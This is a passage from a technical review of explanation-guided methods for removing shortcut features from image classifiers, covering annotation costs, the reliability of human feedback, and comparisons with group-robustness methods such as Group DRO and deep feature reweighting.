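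None of the methods fully repaired the vision transformers. RR-ClArC reduced their measured sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00 for all three artifacts, but accuracy on the poisoned sets rose by at most six points. Zero sensitivity was therefore not enough to show that the networks were repaired, possibly because the CAV represented only part of what the artifact changed in the activations.

The researchers also ran tests on heart recordings, with static noise in half of the recordings for one disease. Adding the noise to every test recording lowered the uncorrected network's overall accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but the network wrongly diagnosed that disease in 43% of the recordings without the disease. RRR reduced this rate to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%. When there are many possible diagnoses, a test for a shortcut should therefore report errors for the affected class as well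 as overall accuracy.

Relevance was again a poor measure of whether the correction had worked. RRR lowered the false-positive rate, but the share of relevance on the noisy second of the recording rose from 48% to 57%.

### When one correction makes another shortcut worse

In 2023, Pahde and colleagues found no new shortcuts after their three rounds, but warned that retraining more of the network to remove a strong shortcut might introduce new ones. This is a problem in cases like VGG-16 and the inserted text, where retraining only the last layers did too little. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it has switched to features relevant to the task.

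A correction can cause harm even if the network learns nothing new. Suppose a bird's shape adds 3 points to the correct class's lead, a background adds 2 when it matches the class, and a watermark adds 4. Each cue subtracts the same amount when it is misleading. A bird with a matching background and a misleading watermark gets 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the network classifies it correctly. If a correction removes the background's influence, which had been offsetting part of the watermark's effect, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the network gets the answer wrong.

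Alavi found this effect in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, with a watermark as a second shortcut. The correction replaced one or both cues at random in the training images.

| Cues corrected | Accuracy, only watermark misleading | Accuracy, only background misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
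| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Correcting either cue alone improved accuracy on the worst group but reduced it on images where the other cue was misleading. In a harder test on images of cats and dogs with eight inserted shortcuts, correcting four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

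These corrections edited the training images, whereas R2R's three rounds used RRR, so the effect may differ in size. The results don't contradict the drop in plaster relevance after the marker correction, because a penalty can weaken a second shortcut if the network represents the two with overlapping features. It may not do so when the features are separate, so developers should retest every known artifact after each round, including combinations.

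### When the poisoned test is misleading

A pasted plaster or ruler may cover part of the lesion, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. If it does, even a network that ignores plasters completely would make more mistakes on the poisoned set. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected networks on the same poisoned images is still useful, but accuracy on them needn't return to its original level. Pasting patches of plain skin of the same size and shape in the same places would help show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from hiding the lesion.

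The test can also make the network appear less dependent on an artifact than it is. Its cut-outs come from masks computed with the CAV, and if a mask misses part of the artifact, the poisoned images will too. In the 2025 study, such masks for the microscope circle covered mostly the border.

A test that changes one artifact at a time and counts changed predictions can miss shortcuts when the model relies on several. Suppose the right evidence adds 3 to the correct class's lead and three shortcuts add 2 each, so the lead is 9. Reversing any one shortcut, so that it subtracts 2 instead, lowers the lead to 5 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Reversing all three lowers the lead to −3 and changes the prediction.

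This happened in Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts. A search that looked for changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs. A search that measured changes in the score found all eight, because it compared each edit with edits known to be irrelevant. That comparison let it detect effects too small to change the prediction. R2R's poisoned tests have the same weakness if they count only correct answers, but developers can record the scores without extra work.

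### When the search stops too early

R2R stops when it finds no further weakness, so if the search misses one, the cycle ends with the network still faulty. In the 2025 study, one of the vision transformers scored 93% on clean images of the digestive tract and 42% when every image had a timestamp. But when Pahde and colleagues grouped its explanations and looked at a typical one from each group, none focused mainly on the timestamp. The groups differed in medically valid features, so a reviewer relying on this tool would have had no reason to start a correction.

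A search for outliers can also miss a common shortcut. Insertion tubes appeared mostly in images of healthy digestive tracts, and VGG16 relied on them to classify images as healthy. SpRAy placed these images close together but did not separate them from the rest. The set of typical explanations revealed the problem this time, so the best tool varied with the network and the artifact.

Some researchers are trying to automate the search. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method for vision transformers that traces how strongly one internal concept influences another, then looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in a set of images. The paper reports examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a transformer trained on ImageNet. The choice of images matters. In the horse library, 95% of the horses have the watermark, so this rule would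 miss it unless someone supplied a different set in which few horses had it.

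## What the feedback costs and how to get it more cheaply

Each artifact that Reveal to Revise uncovers needs its own labels, masks or concept examples. The work this takes depends on how long each judgement takes, how many judgements the correction needs, and how many pictures someone has to look through to find the ones that contain the artifact.

### Annotation times and a worked budget

In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) timed online workers who marked objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. Clicking on an object took a median of 2.4 seconds, and drawing a loose squiggle on it took 10.9 seconds. They used published times for other kinds of feedback: 1 second to say whether a kind of object is present, 10.2 seconds to draw a box and 79 seconds to trace an exact outline. *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) reports similar figures, with 0.8 seconds to answer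 a yes-or-no question about one point in a picture and 80 seconds to trace an outline.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures and 4% of them, or 400, carry an artifact. The last column of this table adds the time needed to find those 400 by looking at every picture for one second.

| What people supply | Number | Seconds each | Time | Time including the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact masks | 400 | 79 | 8.8 hours | 11.6 hours |
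| Boxes | 400 | 10.2 | 1.1 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Clicks | 400 | 2.4 | 16 minutes | 3.0 hours |
| Group labels | 10,000 | 1 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Concept examples, half with the artifact | 200 | 1 | 3 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Verdicts on generated images, per round | 1,000 | 5 | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| One rule about a named concept | 1 | 60 | 1 minute | 1 minute |

The times for masks, boxes, clicks and yes-or-no labels come from the sources above, but applying them to artifacts is an assumption. The number of concept examples, the number of verdicts, and the times for a verdict and a rule are also assumptions. The group labels take only one second each because the class labels already exist. The rule itself takes almost no time, but it works only if the model already has a reliable named concept for the artifact, and building such a model can take far more work than anything else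 in the table.

Finding pictures that contain the artifact takes nearly all the time needed to collect the concept examples. If 4% of the pictures have it, someone has to look at about 2,500 to find 100 that do. If all 400 affected pictures are in one class of 1,000 pictures, and the developer knows which class, looking through 250 pictures from that class is enough and takes about four minutes. The CAV should come from a single class anyway.

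Small error rates also do more harm when the artifact is rare. If workers wrongly reported the artifact in 1% of the 9,600 clean pictures, they would add 96 false cases to the 400 real ones, so about a fifth of the "affected" group would be wrong. Having three people label every picture would reduce such errors but raise the time needed for the group labels to 8.3 hours. Having a second person check only the pictures that the first person marked would take less time.

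The experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* give a very rough guide to how long rationales take to collect. Participants reviewed 45 textbook passages in an average of 19 minutes in one experiment and 24 in another, or 25 to 32 seconds per passage. These averages include instructions, questionnaires and waiting time, and only one of the three groups edited the list of important words. At 25 seconds each, rationales for 400 texts would take 2.8 hours. Using a single list of forbidden words for the whole collection avoids most of this work.

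### How many masks are enough

Masking takes much less time if a correction needs masks for only some of the pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues gave each method masks for random subsets of the training pictures, RRR overcame the grey squares with only a few dozen. In the worked example, 40 exact masks would take 53 minutes, plus 17 minutes to find 40 affected pictures. That is 70 minutes instead of 11.6 hours, and not much more than the 42 minutes for concept examples.

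The grey squares differ only in shade and in which corner they occupy, so a few dozen examples cover most of what the network has to ignore. Real artifacts such as plasters and rulers may need more examples, because they vary much more in shape, colour and position.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, drew boxes around the object the network should use, so nobody had to know the shortcut or find the pictures containing it. Their main training penalty, the energy loss, rewards a high value of

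E = positive attribution inside the box / all positive attribution

If a horse picture has 6 units of positive attribution inside the box and 4 outside, E is 0.6. Training can raise E by making the network rely less on the background or more on the horse. The loss doesn't specify where inside the box the attribution should fall, so the network can ignore any background in the corners of the box. The researchers compared this loss with an L1 loss, which measures the difference between the heatmap and the whole box and so pushes the network to use everything inside the box.

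On PASCAL VOC 2007, drawing boxes on 1% of the training pictures (25 pictures) raised E by up to 23 percentage points and lowered the F1 score by only 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the pictures gave nearly the same result as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% had almost no effect on the results with the energy loss but made them much worse with the L1 loss.

This robustness probably doesn't carry over to masks drawn around an artifact. An oversized box around a horse is fairly harmless because it only leaves some of the background unpenalised. But one around a plaster may cover part of the mole, and RRR would then discourage the network from using that part.

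E measures the same heatmaps that training optimised, so the results on PASCAL VOC are weak evidence that the classifier was repaired. A better test used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite photographs in which every training landbird appears on land and every training waterbird on water. The test pictures show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. Rao and colleagues used boxes on 1% of the training pictures and B-cos networks, which are designed to make each pixel's contribution easy to calculate.

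| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Backgrounds, worst group | Backgrounds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

For the last two columns, the researchers reversed the task and trained the network to classify the background, using the area outside the boxes as the region to rely on. The network could therefore learn either task from the same pictures and labels, depending on the feedback. But even with the energy loss, it misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land. Boxes on 1% of the pictures improved the results but left much of the problem in place. In the worked example, 1% would be 100 boxes, which take 17 minutes to draw.

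### How precise the masks have to be

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones. This was true of RRR on handwritten digits, but their results on clothing pictures support the conclusion less. The figures are percentage-point changes in test accuracy from the uncorrected network's 58.3%.

| Method | Correct masks | Masks covering half the square | Masks on an irrelevant area |
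|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| CAIPI's altered copies | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

With half masks, RRR lost about seven points and CAIPI lost most of its gain. CDEP was again suspiciously insensitive to where the masks were. HINT gained 21 points from incomplete feedback and nothing from complete feedback, so its score on this dataset seems to depend on something other than mask quality. Someone with a small budget for masks would do best with RRR here, since its score fell little with incomplete masks and barely changed with meaningless ones.

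### Masks and labels from other models

Computing masks from a CAV requires 200 concept examples instead of 400 outlines, which saves almost 11 hours in the worked example. Pahde and colleagues found that this substitution lowered accuracy on poisoned images by eight points in one network and not at all in another.

Segmentation models, which outline objects automatically, avoid the need for a CAV. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) used one, Segment Anything, to separate birds from backgrounds, but only to measure how much of a heatmap fell on each. If one click per picture produced a usable outline, 400 masks would take 16 minutes instead of 8.8 hours, plus the search. A person would still have to decide which outlined region is the shortcut.

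A vision-language model can find the relevant region from a written description. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions that scores how well a picture matches a text. Their method, GALS, works as follows:

1. Write a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" once for the whole dataset.
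2. For each training picture, compute a Grad-CAM heatmap of the match between picture and phrase.
3. Scale the heatmap to between 0 and 1 and call it A.
4. Train the classifier with the added penalty λ Σ |g(1 − A)|, where g is the input gradient at each pixel.

This is a form of RRR with graded masks. A pixel that CLIP scores as irrelevant has an A of 0 and gets the full penalty, while a pixel with an A of 0.8 gets a fifth of it.

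On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was 15 points higher than with the best alternative that also needed no labels for individual pictures. When 5% of the training birds had the opposite background, the lead was only 2.9 points. On photographs of five kinds of red meat, with no single known shortcut, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2%.

CLIP often did worse than an ordinary network when it classified the landbirds and waterbirds itself. A model may therefore be able to locate a bird even if it can't classify it, and GALS only needs the model to locate the bird.

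In gender classification, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed, partly because the network misclassified more men. It labelled 74.2% of women correctly, up from 66.8%, but 79.8% of men, down from 83.6%.

The heatmaps from CLIP have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A small ruler touching a mole could fall in the same cell as the mole, so the classifier could use the ruler without being penalized. Petryk and colleagues also show cases where CLIP highlighted the wrong thing and the classifier then did the same, and they warn that CLIP may pass on stereotypes from its training captions. Newer vision-language models may locate objects more precisely, but they wouldn't remove the method's main limit, which is that the shortcut must occupy different pixels from the useful features.

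Eye tracking would collect feedback while people do their ordinary work. Bearman and colleagues list it among the kinds of supervision that take much less effort than outlines but produce less accurate segmentation models. It also doesn't record why someone looked at something, which is a problem when the goal is to remove shortcuts. A dermatologist may look at a ruler to measure a mole, and training that treats everything she looked at as evidence would teach the network to use the ruler.

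Language models can also judge explanations or supply labels, but a person needs to check their answers. When Wang and colleagues asked language models to judge a text classifier directly, the models missed many biased predictions. A random check can easily overlook this kind of failure. If a vision-language model labelled the 10,000 pictures and a person checked 200 at random, only about eight of the 200 would contain the artifact, too few to estimate how many the model misses. Choosing more of the 200 from the pictures that a CAV ranks highly would turn up more real cases for the same effort.

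### How reliable people's feedback is

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users who see many good explanations first stop checking carefully, and whether those who see many bad ones first reject everything. The 713 participants, recruited online, saw blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared.

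In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 photographs in one session. Halfway through, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for one group and fell from 80% to 40% for another, while it stayed at 60% for the third. Feedback quality, measured as the share of the true face area that the final box covered, was 0.76 for the first two groups and 0.75 for the third.

The order did affect agreement with wrong boxes on difficult photographs, measured as the overlap between the participant's final box and the classifier's. Agreement was 0.19 for people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two groups, so early errors seem to have made people slightly more sceptical. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so even someone who corrected every box perfectly would have scored about 0.125.

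In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that their feedback had updated the classifier in between. Depending on the group, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes in the first session were correct. The second session was the same for everyone. Feedback quality in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups, and 0.68 to 0.70 for wrong boxes alone. Ratings of trust and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

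The difficulty of the photographs affected feedback quality much more than their order did. In the first experiment, quality was 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on difficult ones. A developer would therefore gain more by giving people clearer pictures or more time than by reordering the pictures. The task was also simpler than finding a shortcut, because everyone knew that the face was the right answer. People only had to place a box, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise that a plausible cue was irrelevant.

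### Effects on users' trust

Giving feedback can change what users think of a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers 90 photographs with boxes from a simulated face detector. Everyone judged whether each result was correct. In half of the conditions, the researchers also asked participants to fix the boxes and told them the system would learn from their corrections. Depending on the condition, the detector's accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant over three rounds, but every participant saw 18 errors in total.

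People who fixed the boxes rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, even when it was improving. The effects were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in perceived accuracy and 4.9% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember.

That experiment couldn't separate the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning, because the same participants did both. The 2026 extension, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, added the missing combinations and analysed 107 participants, some of them from the original study. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Participants who corrected boxes thought the system had changed for the worse, but the differences in trust and in estimated accuracy were not significant. The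 extension's abstract nevertheless states that feedback lowered both.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used a text classifier that listed its five most important words. Correcting the words had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The researchers think this is because choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like fixing mistakes. This remains a hypothesis because the text and image tasks also differed in other ways.

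Participants misjudged the system's progress. Its accuracy stayed at 80% in all three of the newer experiments, yet they thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. XIL repeats until the model is "good enough", and these results suggest that users' impressions are a poor way to judge that, so it is safer to measure accuracy on a test set without the shortcut.

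Users may also stop giving feedback if their corrections seem to have no effect. For this reason, Kulesza and colleagues, as cited by Teso and colleagues, include always honouring feedback among their principles for correcting models through explanations. Feedback that seems to be ignored is a particular risk with CAIPI, which needs many corrections before the model changes noticeably.

### The cost of tuning and of expert time

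The example budget covers only the feedback. Someone also has to find the shortcut, choose the settings for the correction and check the result. The last two steps may need group labels for the validation images.

Suppose a developer tries five penalty weights, four layers and two types of CAV. At half an hour per training run, the 40 runs take 20 hours of computing. Looking at 20 heatmaps per run for five seconds each takes a person another 67 minutes, longer than collecting the concept examples. These figures are invented, but the search is no larger than those in published work. Rao and colleagues trained every configuration with three penalty weights and evaluated each network at every saved stage of training. They also found that applying the penalty at a middle layer instead of the input made training 1.7 times as fast, with similar improvements in the heatmaps.

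Reviewing SpRAy clusters can take longer still. If there are ten classes with ten clusters each, and an expert looks at ten pictures per cluster for five seconds each, one pass takes 83 minutes. Doing this for attributions at three layers takes more than four hours. That is about six times as long as collecting the concept examples, and a dermatologist's time costs much more per hour than an online worker's. Since SpRAy's labels can be wrong, someone may also need to check the pictures in a suspicious cluster one by one.

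Correcting one shortcut may reveal another. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised a classifier for using the coloured patches in skin images, they noticed from the heatmaps that dark corners were also a possible shortcut, which they hadn't known before. Correcting that would require new masks or concept examples and another round of tuning.

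## How these repairs compare with training on group labels

In the worked budget, labelling 10,000 pictures by group took 2.8 hours, less time than drawing exact masks for the 400 affected ones. A developer who has these labels can also train on them directly, without heatmaps, masks or CAVs. Delzer and Bender point out that researchers working on group labels and those working on explanations mostly cite work from their own communities, and that papers introducing a method usually compare it with only a few others.

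### Weighting the groups with the highest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the average loss of the group that is doing worst:

L = max over groups g of (mean loss in group g)

Suppose a network that uses the corner rule has a loss of 0.05 on marked horses and on cows, but 3 on the 50 unmarked horses. The average loss over all 2,000 pictures is only 0.12, but Group DRO's loss is 3, so Group DRO concentrates training on the unmarked horses.

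Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train on all the groups but give each a weight q_g, because training is less stable when the software picks only the worst group at each step. The weight changes by

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss of group g)

and the software then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With equal starting weights and η = 0.1, one update for each group raises the unmarked horses' weight from 33% to 40%. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

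The weights don't help if the network memorises the 50 horses, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on two benchmarks. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures, most with a matching background, and its smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, the shortcut is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.

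| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training picture correctly, including the rare ones. Strong weight decay and early stopping prevent this, so the networks make some training errors. Under ordinary training, most of these errors are in the rare group, where they hardly affect the average. Group DRO shifts them to other groups.

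Small groups are still easier to memorise than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. With strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight based on its size. It came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds but not on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are more common when the sentences contradict each other. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

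### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still detect the right features but give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a version of Waterbirds where every training bird had a matching background. Their network reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

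On Waterbirds, the network's score was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If each cue is 1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird", and the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In a balanced set, the background cue is wrong as often as it is right, so its best weight is zero.

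Deep feature reweighting (DFR) finds the new weights as follows:

1. Train a network normally on all the data.
2. Collect a smaller set with equal numbers from every group, preferably pictures that the network has not trained on.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the balanced set by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that encourages it to drop irrelevant features.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

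The software computes each picture's features only once, so fitting the new layer takes minutes even for 1.2 million pictures. The balanced set is usually too small to train a whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer.

DFR can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In one test, a simple digit in the top half of each picture always indicated whether the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The network's features contained too little information about the vehicle to classify it accurately.

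Both methods need someone to label the groups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) instead guess the groups from a network's mistakes. They train one network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on data in which each of these examples appears λ times. In the horse library, the first network would get the 50 unmarked horses wrong, and a λ of 19 would make them count as 950. The first network's training has to stop early, because once the network has memorised the 50 horses, it no longer gets them wrong.

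On four benchmarks, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues still needed group labels on the validation set to choose λ and the length of the first run.

### What favours each approach

Group methods don't require knowing how the model represents the shortcut. A colour cast has no region to mask, and gender may not correspond to one direction in the activations, but a person can label both. Sometimes the labels already exist, for example when a file records which hospital made a slide. Group methods also have few settings to tune, and they can't fail because of a tilted CAV or a poor image generator.

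Kirichenko and colleagues add that almost all methods for removing shortcuts, including those that don't train on group labels, use a group-labelled validation set to choose their settings. They argue that anyone with such a set should train on it too. Their argument also applies to Delzer and Bender's runs of RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, which used group labels to choose the final network.

The argument for explanation-guided methods is strongest when the smallest groups have very few pictures. If a group has only eight training pictures, giving them more weight doesn't show the network what other pictures from that group look like, and the network can lower its loss by memorising them. RR-ClArC's penalty applies to every training picture once there is a concept activation vector, though eight examples may give a poor one. Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates new pictures for the rare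 groups.

Group DRO cannot upweight a group that has no training examples. Steinmann and colleagues criticise a definition of spurious correlations used in group-robustness research because it leaves out shortcuts that match the label in every example. Explanations can help in this case, as Rao and colleagues' boxes did on Waterbirds-100. DFR can also work, but only if someone finds examples of the missing group for the balanced set.

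### A test with eight pictures in the smallest groups

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) compared the two approaches on nine dataset versions. Eight came from four tasks, listed here with their shortcuts: coloured squares (background brightness), smiling faces (watermark opacity), hair colour (gender), and tumours in the Camelyon17 tissue slides (the hospital's colour cast). Each task had one version with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. All eight versions had 800 training pictures, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, with two in each rare group. The ninth dataset was the ovarian follicles, with 1,205 training pictures and 93 in the smallest group.

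For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and applied every correction to it. The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both in percent, for corrections with the true group labels. "Projection" is P-ClArC with fine-tuning, and "distillation" is counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses no group labels. The last row is the plain mean of the nine results.

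| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | RR-ClArC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
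| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Hair colour, two rare groups | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Hair colour, one rare group | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
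| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. On worst-group accuracy, its lead over RR-ClArC was small, and Group DRO did as well as projection.

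On Camelyon17, by contrast, DFR, projection and Group DRO each raised average group accuracy by about six points in the version with one rare group, while RR-ClArC and distillation brought no gain. Distillation also lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't explain this failure, because judging whether an altered slide still shows a tumour takes expertise in pathology.

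Across the three medical versions (the two from Camelyon17 and the follicles), the mean average group accuracy was 79.3% for distillation and 77.6% for Group DRO, a gap of 1.7 points compared with 12.8 overall. Group DRO had the highest mean worst-group accuracy on these versions, at 65.4%, followed by projection at 64.9%, RR-ClArC at 63.4% and distillation at 49.6%. Three versions of two collections are too few to establish how the methods rank on medical images, but the large overall lead for explanation-guided methods comes mostly from the squares and the faces.

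### Results with SpRAy's labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with group labels from SpRAy, which were sometimes badly wrong for the rare groups. They did this only for the five versions where SpRAy gave usable labels. These are the means over those five versions.

| Labels and measure | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, average group | 69.6% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
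| SpRAy's labels, average group | 65.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| True labels, worst group | 44.0% | 51.2% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| SpRAy's labels, worst group | 38.6% | 48.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

Distillation averaged 85.0% and 64.1% on the same five versions. Among the methods that need labels, Group DRO lost the least, and its worst-group accuracy matched RR-ClArC's once the labels contained errors. On the follicles, SpRAy's labels lowered RR-ClArC's average group accuracy from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

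Some of the changes must be due to chance. On the squares with two rare groups, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's result rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. A seven-point difference between two methods on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Choosing a network from two validation pictures

Much of this instability comes from how the researchers chose the final network. For every method except distillation, they kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. In a version of the data with two rare groups, the four groups have 98, 2, 2 and 98 validation pictures. Each group contributes a quarter of the average, so classifying one more picture correctly adds 12.5 points if it is from a rare group and about 0.26 if it is from a common one.

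Suppose a poorly repaired network has a true accuracy of 50% on both rare groups. It has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four rare validation pictures right. In a search over 40 such networks, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 92% if their errors are independent. A well repaired network with a true accuracy of 90% would get all four right only 66% of the time. A large search can therefore easily select a poor network that got all four right by chance.

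This affected projection on hair colour with one rare group, where validation accuracy was highest with the correction at layer 1 but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On the follicles, a pattern-based CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1% instead of the reported 76.6%. Delzer and Bender think that Group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had fewer settings to search.

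Ordinary validation accuracy would be even more misleading. On the version of Camelyon17 with two rare groups, the uncorrected network scored 99.0% on its validation pictures but 55.3% on the balanced test set. If the shortcut is an artifact, developers can enlarge the rare validation groups by pasting the artifact into clean pictures.

### How fair the comparison was

Seven of the nine networks classified every training picture correctly before any correction. Their loss was close to zero in every group, so Group DRO had little error left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues used Group DRO from the start of training on the task, with regularisation to prevent memorising. Delzer and Bender's design reflects the situation of a developer who has to repair an existing network, but it may underestimate how much Group DRO can help someone willing to train again.

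DFR had the same problem because it had no held-out pictures. It used a balanced set of 32 training pictures, except on the follicles, where it used 372 and gained ten points. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, reusing training pictures lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA. Holding pictures back would have been difficult here because each rare group had only ten pictures for training and validation together.

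DFR's poor results on the squares are more likely due to the lack of new examples than to the layer it retrains. Delzer and Bender suggest the layer matters because simple features are easier to separate in earlier ones. But in their own experiments, distillation also retrained only the last layer, and it reached 94.5% on the squares with two rare groups, where DFR reached 52.1%. The last layer's inputs must therefore have contained enough information to classify the squares correctly. DFR might have done much better with a large held-out set.

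Unlike the other methods, distillation had help from a teacher, an "oracle" network trained on data with equal groups. The software generated four altered pictures for each of the 1,000 training and validation pictures, and the teacher judged all 4,000. Judging them would take a person 5.6 hours at the five seconds per verdict assumed in the worked budget, while labelling the 1,000 original pictures by group would take 17 minutes. A person might also make mistakes that the teacher network didn't, especially on tissue slides.

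Sidney Bender, the study's second author, also helped create the distillation method, so the study isn't an independent test of it. The researchers left out A-ClArC because they considered it almost identical to projection, although it had often beaten projection in Dreyer and colleagues' tests. They didn't test RRR or Just Train Twice either. All the tasks had two classes and one intended shortcut. The researchers describe their results as practical trends rather than a definitive ranking.

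### Results with larger groups

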